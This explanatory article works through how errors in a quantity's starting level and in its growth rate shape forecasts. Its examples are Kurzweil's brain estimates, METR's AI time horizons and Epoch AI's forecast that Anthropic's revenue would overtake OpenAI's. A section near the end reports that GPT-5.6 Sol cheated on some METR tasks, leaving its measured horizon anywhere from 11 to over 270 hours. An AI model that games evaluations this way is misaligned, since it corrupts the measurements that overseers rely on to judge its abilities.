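# Growth rate versus starting level in forecasts of technological progress

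## Levels, growth rates and the arithmetic of catching up

A forecast of a growing quantity, such as a country's population or a company's revenue, starts from the quantity's current size and its growth rate. A larger quantity often grows more slowly than a smaller one, as when a large firm with modest growth competes with a small, fast-growing one. For steady growth, simple algebra shows how the length of the forecast determines which of the two numbers matters more and which causes the larger forecast error when it is wrong.

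*A little bit of slope makes up for a lot of y-intercept* (Ousterhout 2015) is a transcript, put online in 2015, of a talk John Ousterhout gave his computer science students at Stanford in January 2012. It makes the popular argument that a straight line that starts lower than another but rises more steeply will eventually cross it. Ousterhout meant this mainly as life advice that how fast people learn matters more than how much they know at the outset, and that employers should hire for aptitude over experience. The talk was one of a series, listed on Stanford's *Thoughts for the Weekend* course page, that filled the last five minutes of his Friday lectures. *Hire for slope, not Y-Intercept* (Rickard 2021) makes the stronger claim that slope is "the only thing that matters in the long run".

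The remark is indisputable as geometry, but it has two limitations as a guide to forecasting. It gives no way to work out how long catching up takes, and Ousterhout mentions the wait only in a joke about people who expect to die before the crossing point. It also depends on both slopes holding, which his own examples call into question, since he describes experienced workers who have "maxed out", meaning that their lines have gone flat. We need evidence to judge whether growth rates will last, but if they do, we can calculate the wait.

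### The terms

The starting level, $A_0$, is the size of a quantity at the date from which a forecast begins. The growth rate, $g$, is its proportional increase per unit of time. When $g$ stays constant the growth is exponential:

$$A(t) = A_0 e^{gt}$$

Here $g$ is the continuous rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction $r$ each year has $g = \ln(1+r)$, so $g$ is 0.182 for growth of 20% a year and 0.470 for 60%. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, or 3.8 years at 20% and just under 1.5 years at 60%.

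On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives

$$\ln A(t) = \ln A_0 + gt$$

and this is a straight line, with the (logged) starting level as its intercept and the growth rate as its slope. So Ousterhout's picture carries over to exponential growth, provided one draws it on the right paper. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of the costs of 53 technologies, begin from the same line, with a negative slope because the costs fall.

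Other kinds of growth bend on such a chart. In super-exponential growth, the proportional rate keeps rising, so doubling times shrink and the line curves upwards. In the hyperbolic form, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must fail before then. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out almost straight, then levels off at a ceiling. These kinds of growth are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Farmer and Lafond point to studies in which computers improved super-exponentially over long periods, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

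### Reaching a mark and passing a rival

Suppose that a quantity grows exponentially and someone wants to know when it will reach a fixed threshold $A^*$. Set $A_0 e^{gt} = A^*$, divide by $A_0$ and take logarithms. This leaves $gt = \ln(A^*/A_0)$, and so

$$t = \frac{\ln(A^*/A_0)}{g}$$

The numerator is the distance to cover on the logarithmic chart and the denominator is the speed.

A rival that is also growing is a harder target than a fixed mark. Let $A$ start ahead of $B$, and let $B$ grow faster. They are equal when $A_0 e^{g_A t} = B_0 e^{g_B t}$. Collect the starting levels on one side and the exponentials on the other, and $A_0/B_0 = e^{(g_B - g_A)t}$, which gives

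$$t = \frac{\ln(A_0/B_0)}{g_B - g_A}$$

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. If $g_B$ is smaller than $g_A$, the formula gives a negative time, which means the lines met in the past, if ever. If $A$ has stopped growing, $g_A$ is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a threshold. Catching up is easiest in this case, which is roughly the situation in Ousterhout's hiring example, where the experienced candidate has levelled off.

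Take $A$ at 100, growing 20% a year, and $B$ at 10, growing 60% a year. The starting levels differ by a factor of ten, so the crossover comes after $\ln 10 / (0.470 - 0.182)$, or about 8.0 years, with both quantities near 430. (The continuous rates matter. Subtracting the percentages directly, 60 minus 20, gives a wrong answer of 5.8 years.)

Now change one number at a time. If $B$ starts at 5 instead of 10, the crossover slips to about 10.4 years. If $B$ starts at 10 but grows 40% a year instead of 60%, it slips to about 14.9 years. The paths run as follows:

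| Year | A (20% a year) | B (starts at 10, 60%) | B with half the start | B with 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 207 | 66 | 33 | 38 |
| 8 | 430 | 430 | 215 | 148 |
| 12 | 892 | 2,815 | 1,407 | 567 |

On a linear chart, $B$'s early years look hopeless. The absolute gap widens from 90 at the start to about 145 in the fifth year before it begins to close, even though $B$ gains proportionally the whole time. A logarithmic chart makes this steady gain visible, because the distance between the lines shrinks by the same amount every year.

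When the two growth rates are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the wait. Ousterhout told his students that the difference in slopes "doesn't have to be that great", which is right if the lines only have to cross eventually. But if $B$ grows 25% a year and $A$ grows 20%, $B$ takes 56 years to make up the same factor of ten, and few forecasts are reliable that far ahead.

### When the level matters more than the rate

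Mistakes in the two inputs behave differently. Suppose a forecaster puts $B$'s starting level too low by a factor of $k$. On the logarithmic chart the whole line drops by $\ln k$ and keeps its slope, so the forecast is wrong by the same factor next year and in thirty years. If the forecaster instead puts the growth rate too low by $\delta$, the line starts in the right place and drifts away from the truth, by $\delta t$ after $t$ years. The mistakes are equally large when $\delta t = \ln k$, that is, at

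$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\delta}$$

Before that date the starting level matters more, and after it the growth rate does.

In the example, halving $B$'s start means $k = 2$, and cutting its growth from 60% to 40% means $\delta = 0.470 - 0.336 = 0.134$ a year. The break-even point is therefore $0.693/0.134$, or 5.2 years. In the paths above, the $B$ with half the start is the lower of the two altered versions in year 4, but by year 8 the slow-growing $B$ has fallen well below it. The original crossover was 8 years away, beyond the break-even point, so the cut in growth delays it more than the halved start does. The reverse is true when the rivals start close enough together. If $A$ had started at 20 instead of 100, the original crossover would come after 2.4 years, a halved start for $B$ would move it to 4.8, and the cut in growth would move it to only 4.5.

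The same rule can be stated in doublings. An error of a factor of $k$ in the starting level changes the number of doublings needed by $\log_2 k$, whatever the distance to the target, so if the estimated start is twice the true level, $B$ needs one more doubling than forecast. The time that doubling takes depends on the target. If the target is a fixed threshold, $B$ itself must double once more, which takes 1.5 years at 60% growth. If the target is $A$, the ratio of $B$ to $A$ must double once more, which takes longer, 2.4 years, because $A$ is also growing.

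In practice, revisions often change both the starting level and the growth rate. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, re-estimated models' time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that models complete at a given success rate, here 50%. With a new set of tasks, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. (METR describes this as progress about 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate about 26% higher.) In logarithms, GPT-5's level rose by $\ln 1.55 = 0.44$ and the growth rate rose by 0.0011 a day, so the two changes have equal effects on a forecast from GPT-5 at a break-even point of about 400 days. For shorter forecasts, the higher starting level matters more. For a forecast that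 starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate rose by only 11%, the break-even point is about three months.

An error in the level can also cause an error in the growth rate. METR traces the change in its trend to lower estimates for older models (those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and higher estimates for recent ones. Errors in the levels at the two ends of the series had produced an error in the slope. Farmer and Lafond estimate a technology's rate from two points, the latest cost and the cost $m$ years earlier, by dividing the logged difference by $m$. If the latest figure is wrong by a factor of $k$, the rate is therefore wrong by $\ln k / m$ in the same direction. In a forecast $m$ years ahead, the rate error contributes as much to the logged forecast error as the level error does.

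### How well anyone knows the rate

The break-even formula requires a value for $\delta$, the error in the growth rate. A forecaster who knew this error would correct it, so in practice one can only estimate its typical size. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the trend rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Their forecasts start from the latest observed cost instead of from a line fitted through all the past data, and they report that this is more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. This is some evidence for giving weight to the current level in short-range forecasts, where the arithmetic implies it should count most.

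In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ yearly changes, is proportional to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated rate. The two terms are equal at $\tau = m$, and the second is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules, so in a forecast from 2013 to 2030 the rate term accounts for only about a third of the expected squared error.

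They also use the model to ask whether one technology will undercut another. The expected gap in log cost is the starting gap plus $\tau$ times the difference in rates, and setting it to zero gives the crossover formula. The actual gap scatters around the expected one, so at the date the formula gives, either technology is equally likely to be cheaper. If solar modules cost twice as much as a competitor with a flat price, and their cost falls at a continuous rate of 0.10 a year, that date is about 7 years away, but there is a real chance that the crossing comes much earlier or later.

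If the shocks are independent and have a yearly standard deviation of $K$, the typical error in the estimated rate is $K/\sqrt{m}$. Putting that in place of $\delta$ gives the distance at which ordinary ignorance of the rate does as much harm as a factor-of-two mistake about the level. For four of the technologies, Farmer and Lafond's estimates imply the following:

| Technology | Trend in log cost per year | Yearly scatter, K | Yearly changes, m | Typical rate error | Break-even with a factor-of-two level error |
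|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 78 | 0.002 | about 300 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 0.026 | about 27 years |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 0.073 | about 9 years |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 0.24 | about 3 years |

These dates are somewhat too late. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, which roughly doubles the squared errors and brings each break-even point forward by a little under a third. A smaller error in the level shortens the time much more. For solar modules, the typical rate error matches a 10% error in the starting cost in under four years.

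The spread between milk and DNA sequencing is only partly due to the length of their records. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly scatter rises with the speed of improvement across the technologies they studied, though they offer no firm explanation for this. So for records of equal length, the growth rates of the fastest-improving technologies tend to be the hardest to estimate. Those are also the technologies for which the growth rate soonest comes to matter more than the starting level in a forecast.

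## The case that the growth rate decides when a threshold is reached

Many forecasts estimate when a growing quantity will reach a fixed threshold, such as when $1,000 will buy as much computing power as a human brain has, or when an AI system will manage a task that takes a person a month. An error of a factor of $k$ in the level moves the date by only $\log_2 k$ doubling times, so a thousandfold error shifts the date by about ten years if the quantity doubles every year. An error in the doubling time changes the length of every remaining doubling. A forecaster can therefore get the level badly wrong and still come close to the right date, as long as the quantity grows fast, the threshold is distant, and the growth rate is right.

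### Errors counted in doublings

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has argued this way for decades. He often cites the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to read all of human DNA in 15 years. As Fortune quotes him, only 1% was complete after seven years and critics called the goal impossible, but seven yearly doublings from 1% are enough to reach 100%. *Expect exponential progress*, a first-person op-ed in the Christian Science Monitor, gives the same figures and puts the 1% mark in the mid-1990s.

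The arithmetic is right. Going from 1% to 100% takes $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ doublings, and a seventh would overshoot to 128%. A critic who assumed that the project would keep adding 1% every seven years would have expected it to take another 693. The level hardly matters here: if the true share had been half a percent, the project would have finished one year later. If the data had doubled every two years instead of every year, the rest would have taken over 13 years. (Kurzweil's figures vary a little. In one talk he put the project at 2% after ten years, which would require 5.6 doublings in the remaining five.)

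An obvious weakness of the example is that Kurzweil tells it knowing how it ended. At the halfway point, he and the critics would have agreed on the 1% figure but disagreed about whether the doubling would continue, and they could not have settled that from the figure.

Kurzweil's argument about the brain is bolder because it concerns a date that was still in the future. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He wrote that estimates that differed by orders of magnitude would "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years." In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the transcript of a panel discussion, Edward Rothstein suggested to him that the brain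 might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26 years.

Strictly, this is an error in the threshold and not in the starting level, but the wait depends only on the ratio of the two, so the effect is the same. A factor of a thousand is 10 doublings, a million 20 and a billion 30, and Kurzweil's answers therefore imply a doubling every ten or eleven months. They fit the formula in his essay reasonably well. For the computing power $C$ that $1,000 buys in year $Y$, he gives

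$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} - 11$$

This reaches $2 \times 10^{16}$ in late 2023. Raising the target by a thousand, a million and a billion delays the date by 8.5, 16 and 23 years, a little less than he told Rothstein. (The growth rate in the formula itself rises over time, which makes later doublings cheaper.)

The formula puts $1,000 of computing at about 4.5 billion calculations per second in 2001, which is 22 doublings short of the brain estimate. If that figure doubles every year, it reaches the estimate in 2023. If it doubles every 18 months, it gets there in 2034, and if it doubles every two years, in 2045. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time can therefore move the date by 22 years, as much as an error of a factor of four million in the brain estimate would at yearly doubling.

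Many disagreements about the brain's computing power are much smaller than that. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second. This is 20 times lower than Kurzweil's figure and would bring Kurzweil's date forward by about four years. Dettmers (2015) disagreed by much more, objecting that Kurzweil had never updated the neuroscience behind his predictions and that discoveries of the previous two years had raised estimates of the brain's computing power by "many orders of magnitude". If "many" means six, the delay is 16 years on Kurzweil's formula and 20 at a steady doubling every year. Such a delay matters a great deal to whether cheap computers match the brain by 2029, the year for which Kurzweil predicted human-level AI, but makes little difference to whether they do so this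 century.

The larger the error in the estimated level, the more the argument depends on the trend continuing, because the extra doublings still have to happen. If Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of a billion, growth would have to continue for 26 more years at a rate that had already lasted two decades beyond the forecast. The threshold also concerns only hardware, and Kurzweil says that enough computing power is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability.

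### From human working time to a date

Making the same argument about AI ability requires a scale on which ability can double. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the scale behind METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 software and research tasks. One, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds; another, making a trading simulator run faster, takes a programmer eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

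They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. So when $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

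The horizon of any single model is much less certain than that. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated across models. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI systems, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon and leaves the slope unchanged. They therefore trust the slope more than any one model's horizon.

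A stricter standard of success has a similar effect. At an 80% success rate, horizons are four to six times shorter, but the doubling time is 204 days, almost the same as the original 207. Horizons also depend on whose working times are used to measure task length. On a handful of real programming issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If using maintainers' times had made every horizon 18 times shorter, reaching a given threshold would take 4.2 more doublings, or 2.4 years at 207 days each.

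This protection fails when an error affects some models more than others. Kwa and colleagues repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated how long a human would take. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the times for easy problems, which would understate older models' horizons more than newer ones' and make growth look faster. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had a horizon 7.8 times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while the newer o1's horizon was slightly longer.

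### The date of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. To see how far errors in their data could move the date, they perturbed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled tasks, runs and models, changed the settings of the fit, and multiplied each task's human time by a random factor. The central estimate was mid-2029, and the middle 80% of dates spanned about two years. They attribute this narrow range to the growth rate, since their analysis gave little weight to doubling times much longer than eight months.

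Replacing the long trend with the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone moved the date by much more, putting the median in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that fit because it used only seven frontier models, but it shows that the choice of growth rate mattered more than the measurement noise.

The comparison somewhat favours that result. The random factors applied to human times were independent from task to task, so they largely cancel out across 170 tasks, but a bias shared by all the human times would not. Kwa and colleagues also left out future changes in the trend and whether their tasks resemble real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

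An appendix illustrates the argument with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. With a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years. It would take another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long, but only another 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long.

This eight-to-one ratio overstates the case, because a factor-of-two error is much more likely in a horizon than in a doubling time. METR's reported intervals allow a fairer comparison. The interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a spread of about 590 days over eight doublings. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the interval for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. That is 2.1 doublings, or about 435 days at 207 days each. The growth rate is still the bigger source of error, though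 not by much. With only five doublings to go, the spread from the growth rate falls to 370 days, and the horizon becomes the bigger source.

Kwa and colleagues make a more robust claim about a longer period. They write that even if all their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would produce AI agents within a decade that can do a large share of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 1.9 years at 207 days each. Cutting o3's horizon tenfold, to 11 minutes, leaves 7.8 doublings to a 40-hour week, which would take 4.4 years. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 470 days, more than twice the measured value, before reaching a week-long horizon took more than ten years. The forecast therefore holds even with a tenfold error in the level, but it depends on growth not slowing by more than half.

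The picture changes for forecasts from a more recent start. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, which is 5.0 doublings short of 167 hours. METR reported doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, depending on whether the fit began in 2024, 2023 or 2019. The wait for a one-month horizon, counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, comes out as follows:

| True horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
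|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes, as measured | 440 days | 650 days | 980 days |
| 160 minutes | 530 days | 780 days | 1,170 days |
| 32 minutes | 730 days | 1,080 days | 1,630 days |

At the fastest rate, overestimating the horizon tenfold means that a threshold is reached about ten months later than forecast. Even with that delay, the one-month horizon arrives sooner than it would on the 2019 trend with no error in the level. This strongly supports the view that the growth rate decides when a threshold is reached.

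But compare the two faster rates. Moving from 89 to 131 days delays the date by 210 days, which is less than the 295 days a tenfold level error costs. The break-even rule, counted in doublings, gives the general answer:

$$t = \frac{\log_2 10}{1/89 - 1/131} \approx 920 \text{ days}$$

For a forecaster choosing between these two rates, a tenfold error in the starting level therefore matters more than the choice of rate in any forecast up to about 2.5 years ahead. With doubling times of 89 and 196 days, the choice of rate starts to matter more after about a year and a half. The one-month threshold is close enough that the level can still matter more than the rate, and the case for ignoring the level gets weaker as AI systems approach the threshold.

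### Similar growth from very different levels

All of this concerns software. The same argument implies that if AI systems start far lower in other kinds of work but improve about as fast, they will lag behind their performance in software by a period one can calculate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this on nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In tasks where a model operates a computer through its screen or browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

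METR put computer use about two years behind. That is consistent with a gap of 40 to 100 times, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling.

Growth rates described as similar can still differ widely, however. Five doublings take ten months if each takes two months, and 30 months if each takes six. That 20-month difference is nearly as large as the whole lag in computer use, so the variation in growth rates among the leading domains matters about as much as a fiftyfold difference in level. Tesla's self-driving system was the slowest case, at 0.6 doublings a year, though METR measured it with a different method. Level errors have little effect on the forecast date only where doublings are fast, and at Tesla's pace a tenfold error shifts the date by five and a half years.

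The evidence is also thin on the points most important to the argument. For several benchmarks METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It had few domains with short horizons, and says it does not know whether such domains will catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that people build benchmarks for tasks on which they expect progress soon, which would make fast growth look more common than it is. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but METR studied only domains for which someone had chosen to build a benchmark.

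In its more recent summary, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range is three orders of magnitude and all the horizons grow at the same rate, the last tasks trail the first by ten doublings. That lag is about 2.4 years if each doubling takes 89 days and 5.4 years if each takes 196 days.

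### When nobody can measure the level

The level errors so far have been modest multiples or hypothetical, but an actual measurement from June 2026 was worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some of the tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

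The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 400 days at the fastest of METR's rates and 900 at the slowest. Starting from 11.3 hours, the one-month horizon is 3.9 doublings away, or nearly a year at 89 days per doubling. Starting from 71 hours, it is under four months away at the same rate. On the highest figure, GPT-5.6 Sol has already passed it. These differences come from the starting level, so a more precise growth rate would not resolve them.

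A defender of the growth-rate view has two replies. First, the spread looks huge in hours but amounts to little more than a year at the faster pace, so a forecast for the middle of the next decade can ignore it. Second, the trend itself is evidence about the level. A line through a dozen earlier models predicts roughly where the next one should be, and when the direct measurement is this poor, the prediction may be the better guide. METR reasoned partly in this way when it judged what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, drawing on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Farmer and Lafond instead started their forecasts from the latest observation, but they were working with recorded costs, which are far easier to observe than the ability of a model that cheats.

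The first reply is sound for long-range forecasts. The second holds only while the trend continues, which is hard to check because of the same bad measurement. The increase from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.1 doublings on the lowest figure for Sol and more than 5.7 on the highest. These imply recent growth rates that differ by a factor of five, so forecasters who don't know how capable the newest model is cannot tell whether growth has sped up or slowed since the previous one.

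### Abilities that barely exist yet

Erdil's objection goes further. He accepts that extrapolation often predicts the rate of progress well for tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. But there is no trend to extend for tasks they cannot do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks.

Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts based on the AI of their day. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers, he estimated that reaching it would take a century or longer. In 2016 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and could not do. Erdil points out that it omits the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation. A forecaster who had measured the growth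 of everything in the table would have missed them.

Some of this difficulty arises because a test with no easy questions can make a weak model appear to have no ability at all. GPT-3 scored zero on METR's longer tasks and GPT-3.5 scored about 1%, so a forecaster in 2022 who had only those tasks would have seen almost no progress. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, and the early models showed measurable growth on these. The doubling time was 207 days for the full trend since 2019 and 172 days for newer models on the longer tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

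That remedy needs an easier version of the same ability, and there may not be one. Erdil mentions robotics and remote office work, which had no good benchmarks when he wrote. He prefers to estimate a task's difficulty from what the human brain needs to do it. He thinks AI developers can already match the brain's computing power, the computation it uses to learn up to age 30 and, for most tasks, the data a person learns from, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm using at most $10^{45}$ operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics.

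From this he roughly estimates the probability of human-level AI by 2030. He puts the computing developers have used so far at between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He assumes that the amount needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the current total and $10^{45}$. Thousandfold growth from $10^{30}$ would cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

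Erdil warns against relying on either the present level of abilities or their present rate of change, so his objection doesn't support forecasting from the starting level instead. His own method still depends on growth, but in the inputs. If the total so far is $10^{26}$ operations instead of $10^{30}$, the 20% estimate becomes 16%, a small change for a ten-thousandfold difference in the starting level. If the total grows only tenfold by 2030 instead of a thousandfold, the estimate falls to about 7%. It also depends on the assumed distance to the threshold, and would rise to 30% if the upper limit were $10^{40}$ operations instead of $10^{45}$.

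## When a smaller, faster-growing rival overtakes: OpenAI and Anthropic revenue

In early 2026, Epoch AI forecast the date on which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would pass its larger rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The forecast date arrived within months, so this forecast can already be checked, unlike one about human-level AI in 2030.

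### The forecast

Epoch AI gathered public reports of each company's annualized revenue, starting when it first reported $1 billion, and fitted an exponential to each series. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year (90% interval: 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's grew 10-fold (8 to 12). The two trends met in August 2026 (90% interval: February 2026 to April 2027) at about $43 billion.

The crossover formula comes close to this with round figures. At the start of 2026 OpenAI stood at about $20 billion and Anthropic at about $9 billion, so

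$$t = \frac{\ln(20/9)}{\ln 10 - \ln 3.4} = \frac{0.80}{1.08} \approx 0.74 \text{ years}$$

The formula puts the crossover in late September, with both companies just under $50 billion. Starting Anthropic at $10 billion instead of $9 billion moves it five weeks earlier, to late August and $44 billion, which is almost exactly Epoch's answer. Epoch fitted its line to all the past reports, so the line didn't have to pass through the latest one, and for Anthropic it apparently ran slightly above it.

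Epoch found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had recently slowed, which would explain why the latest report fell below the line. When Epoch allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit put the change in July 2025, with revenue growing sevenfold a year afterwards and overtaking OpenAI's in December 2026, four months later than with a single exponential. A statistical test that penalises extra complexity favoured this version by 7 to 1. But the single exponential already fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the data gave only modest help in choosing between the two dates.

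The companies themselves expected much slower growth. Epoch cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and that Anthropic was projecting 4 times or less. Anthropic's earlier targets were lower still. In October 2025, according to Inc. Russia, which cited Reuters' sources, Anthropic was aiming for $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case. With the same starting levels of $9 billion and $20 billion, the formula gives a very wide range of dates:

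| Assumption | Anthropic's yearly growth | OpenAI's yearly growth | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's main fit | 10 times | 3.4 times | September 2026 |
| Epoch's fit with a break | 7 times | 3.4 times | February 2027 |
| The companies' projections, at the top of Anthropic's range | 4 times | 2.2 times | May 2027 |
| Anthropic's best case of October 2025 | 2.9 times | 2.2 times | December 2028 |
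| Anthropic's base case of October 2025 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | in about 80 years |

Epoch AI warned that its intervals reflected only statistical noise in the data and were not all-things-considered forecasts. The intervals did not account for a change in either company's growth rate. In its newsletter, Epoch called extrapolation from recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger.

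### What happened

On the reported figures, Anthropic overtook OpenAI around the end of March 2026, more than four months before Epoch's central date.

Anthropic published several of its own revenue figures, including more than $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May (Willison, 2026). The only figure for early March, just over $19 billion, comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources (Small, 2026). OpenAI published less, but The Information put its revenue above $25 billion at the end of February and judged in April that Anthropic had probably passed it.

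By August, Anthropic's reported revenue run rate was well above OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* compared Bloomberg's figure of more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July with $40 billion for OpenAI, which came from an internal message by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The latest figure for Anthropic, from its filing for a stock market listing, is about $81 billion on October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier by Ehsan's calculation in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

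| Date (2026) | Anthropic | Origin of the figure | OpenAI | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about $9 billion | company | over $20 billion | company |
| End of February to early March | over $19 billion | unnamed sources | over $25 billion | press report |
| Early April | over $30 billion | company | | |
| May | over $47 billion | company | | |
| End of July to early August | over $65 billion | unnamed sources | about $40 billion | leaked internal message |
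| End of September | about $71 billion | calculated from company filing | almost $50 billion | unnamed source, citing what OpenAI told investors |
| End of October | about $81 billion | company filing | | |
| End of November | | | about $50 billion | unnamed sources |

The date when Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's is an estimate, because no report gives both companies' revenue on that day. If each company's revenue grew steadily between the nearest two reports, Anthropic caught up in the last days of March. The estimate is uncertain by a week or two because most of the figures are thresholds ("more than $30 billion").

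Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure because it counts sales already made. OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter. In the second, Anthropic took in $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (Business Standard, 2026). This is consistent with Anthropic overtaking OpenAI around the end of the first quarter.

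OpenAI has not regained its lead over Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Eastmoney's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026) attributes the figure to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

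OpenAI could still retake the lead. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts Anthropic's 2028 revenue target at $190 billion to $200 billion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and will probably finish the year above $50 billion. If it grew at a steady rate from there to its 2028 target, it would take in roughly $100 billion in 2027, about the same as OpenAI's projection. But the companies' projections have been inaccurate so far. Anthropic's run rate passed the $26 billion best case before mid-April.

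### How accounting moves the date

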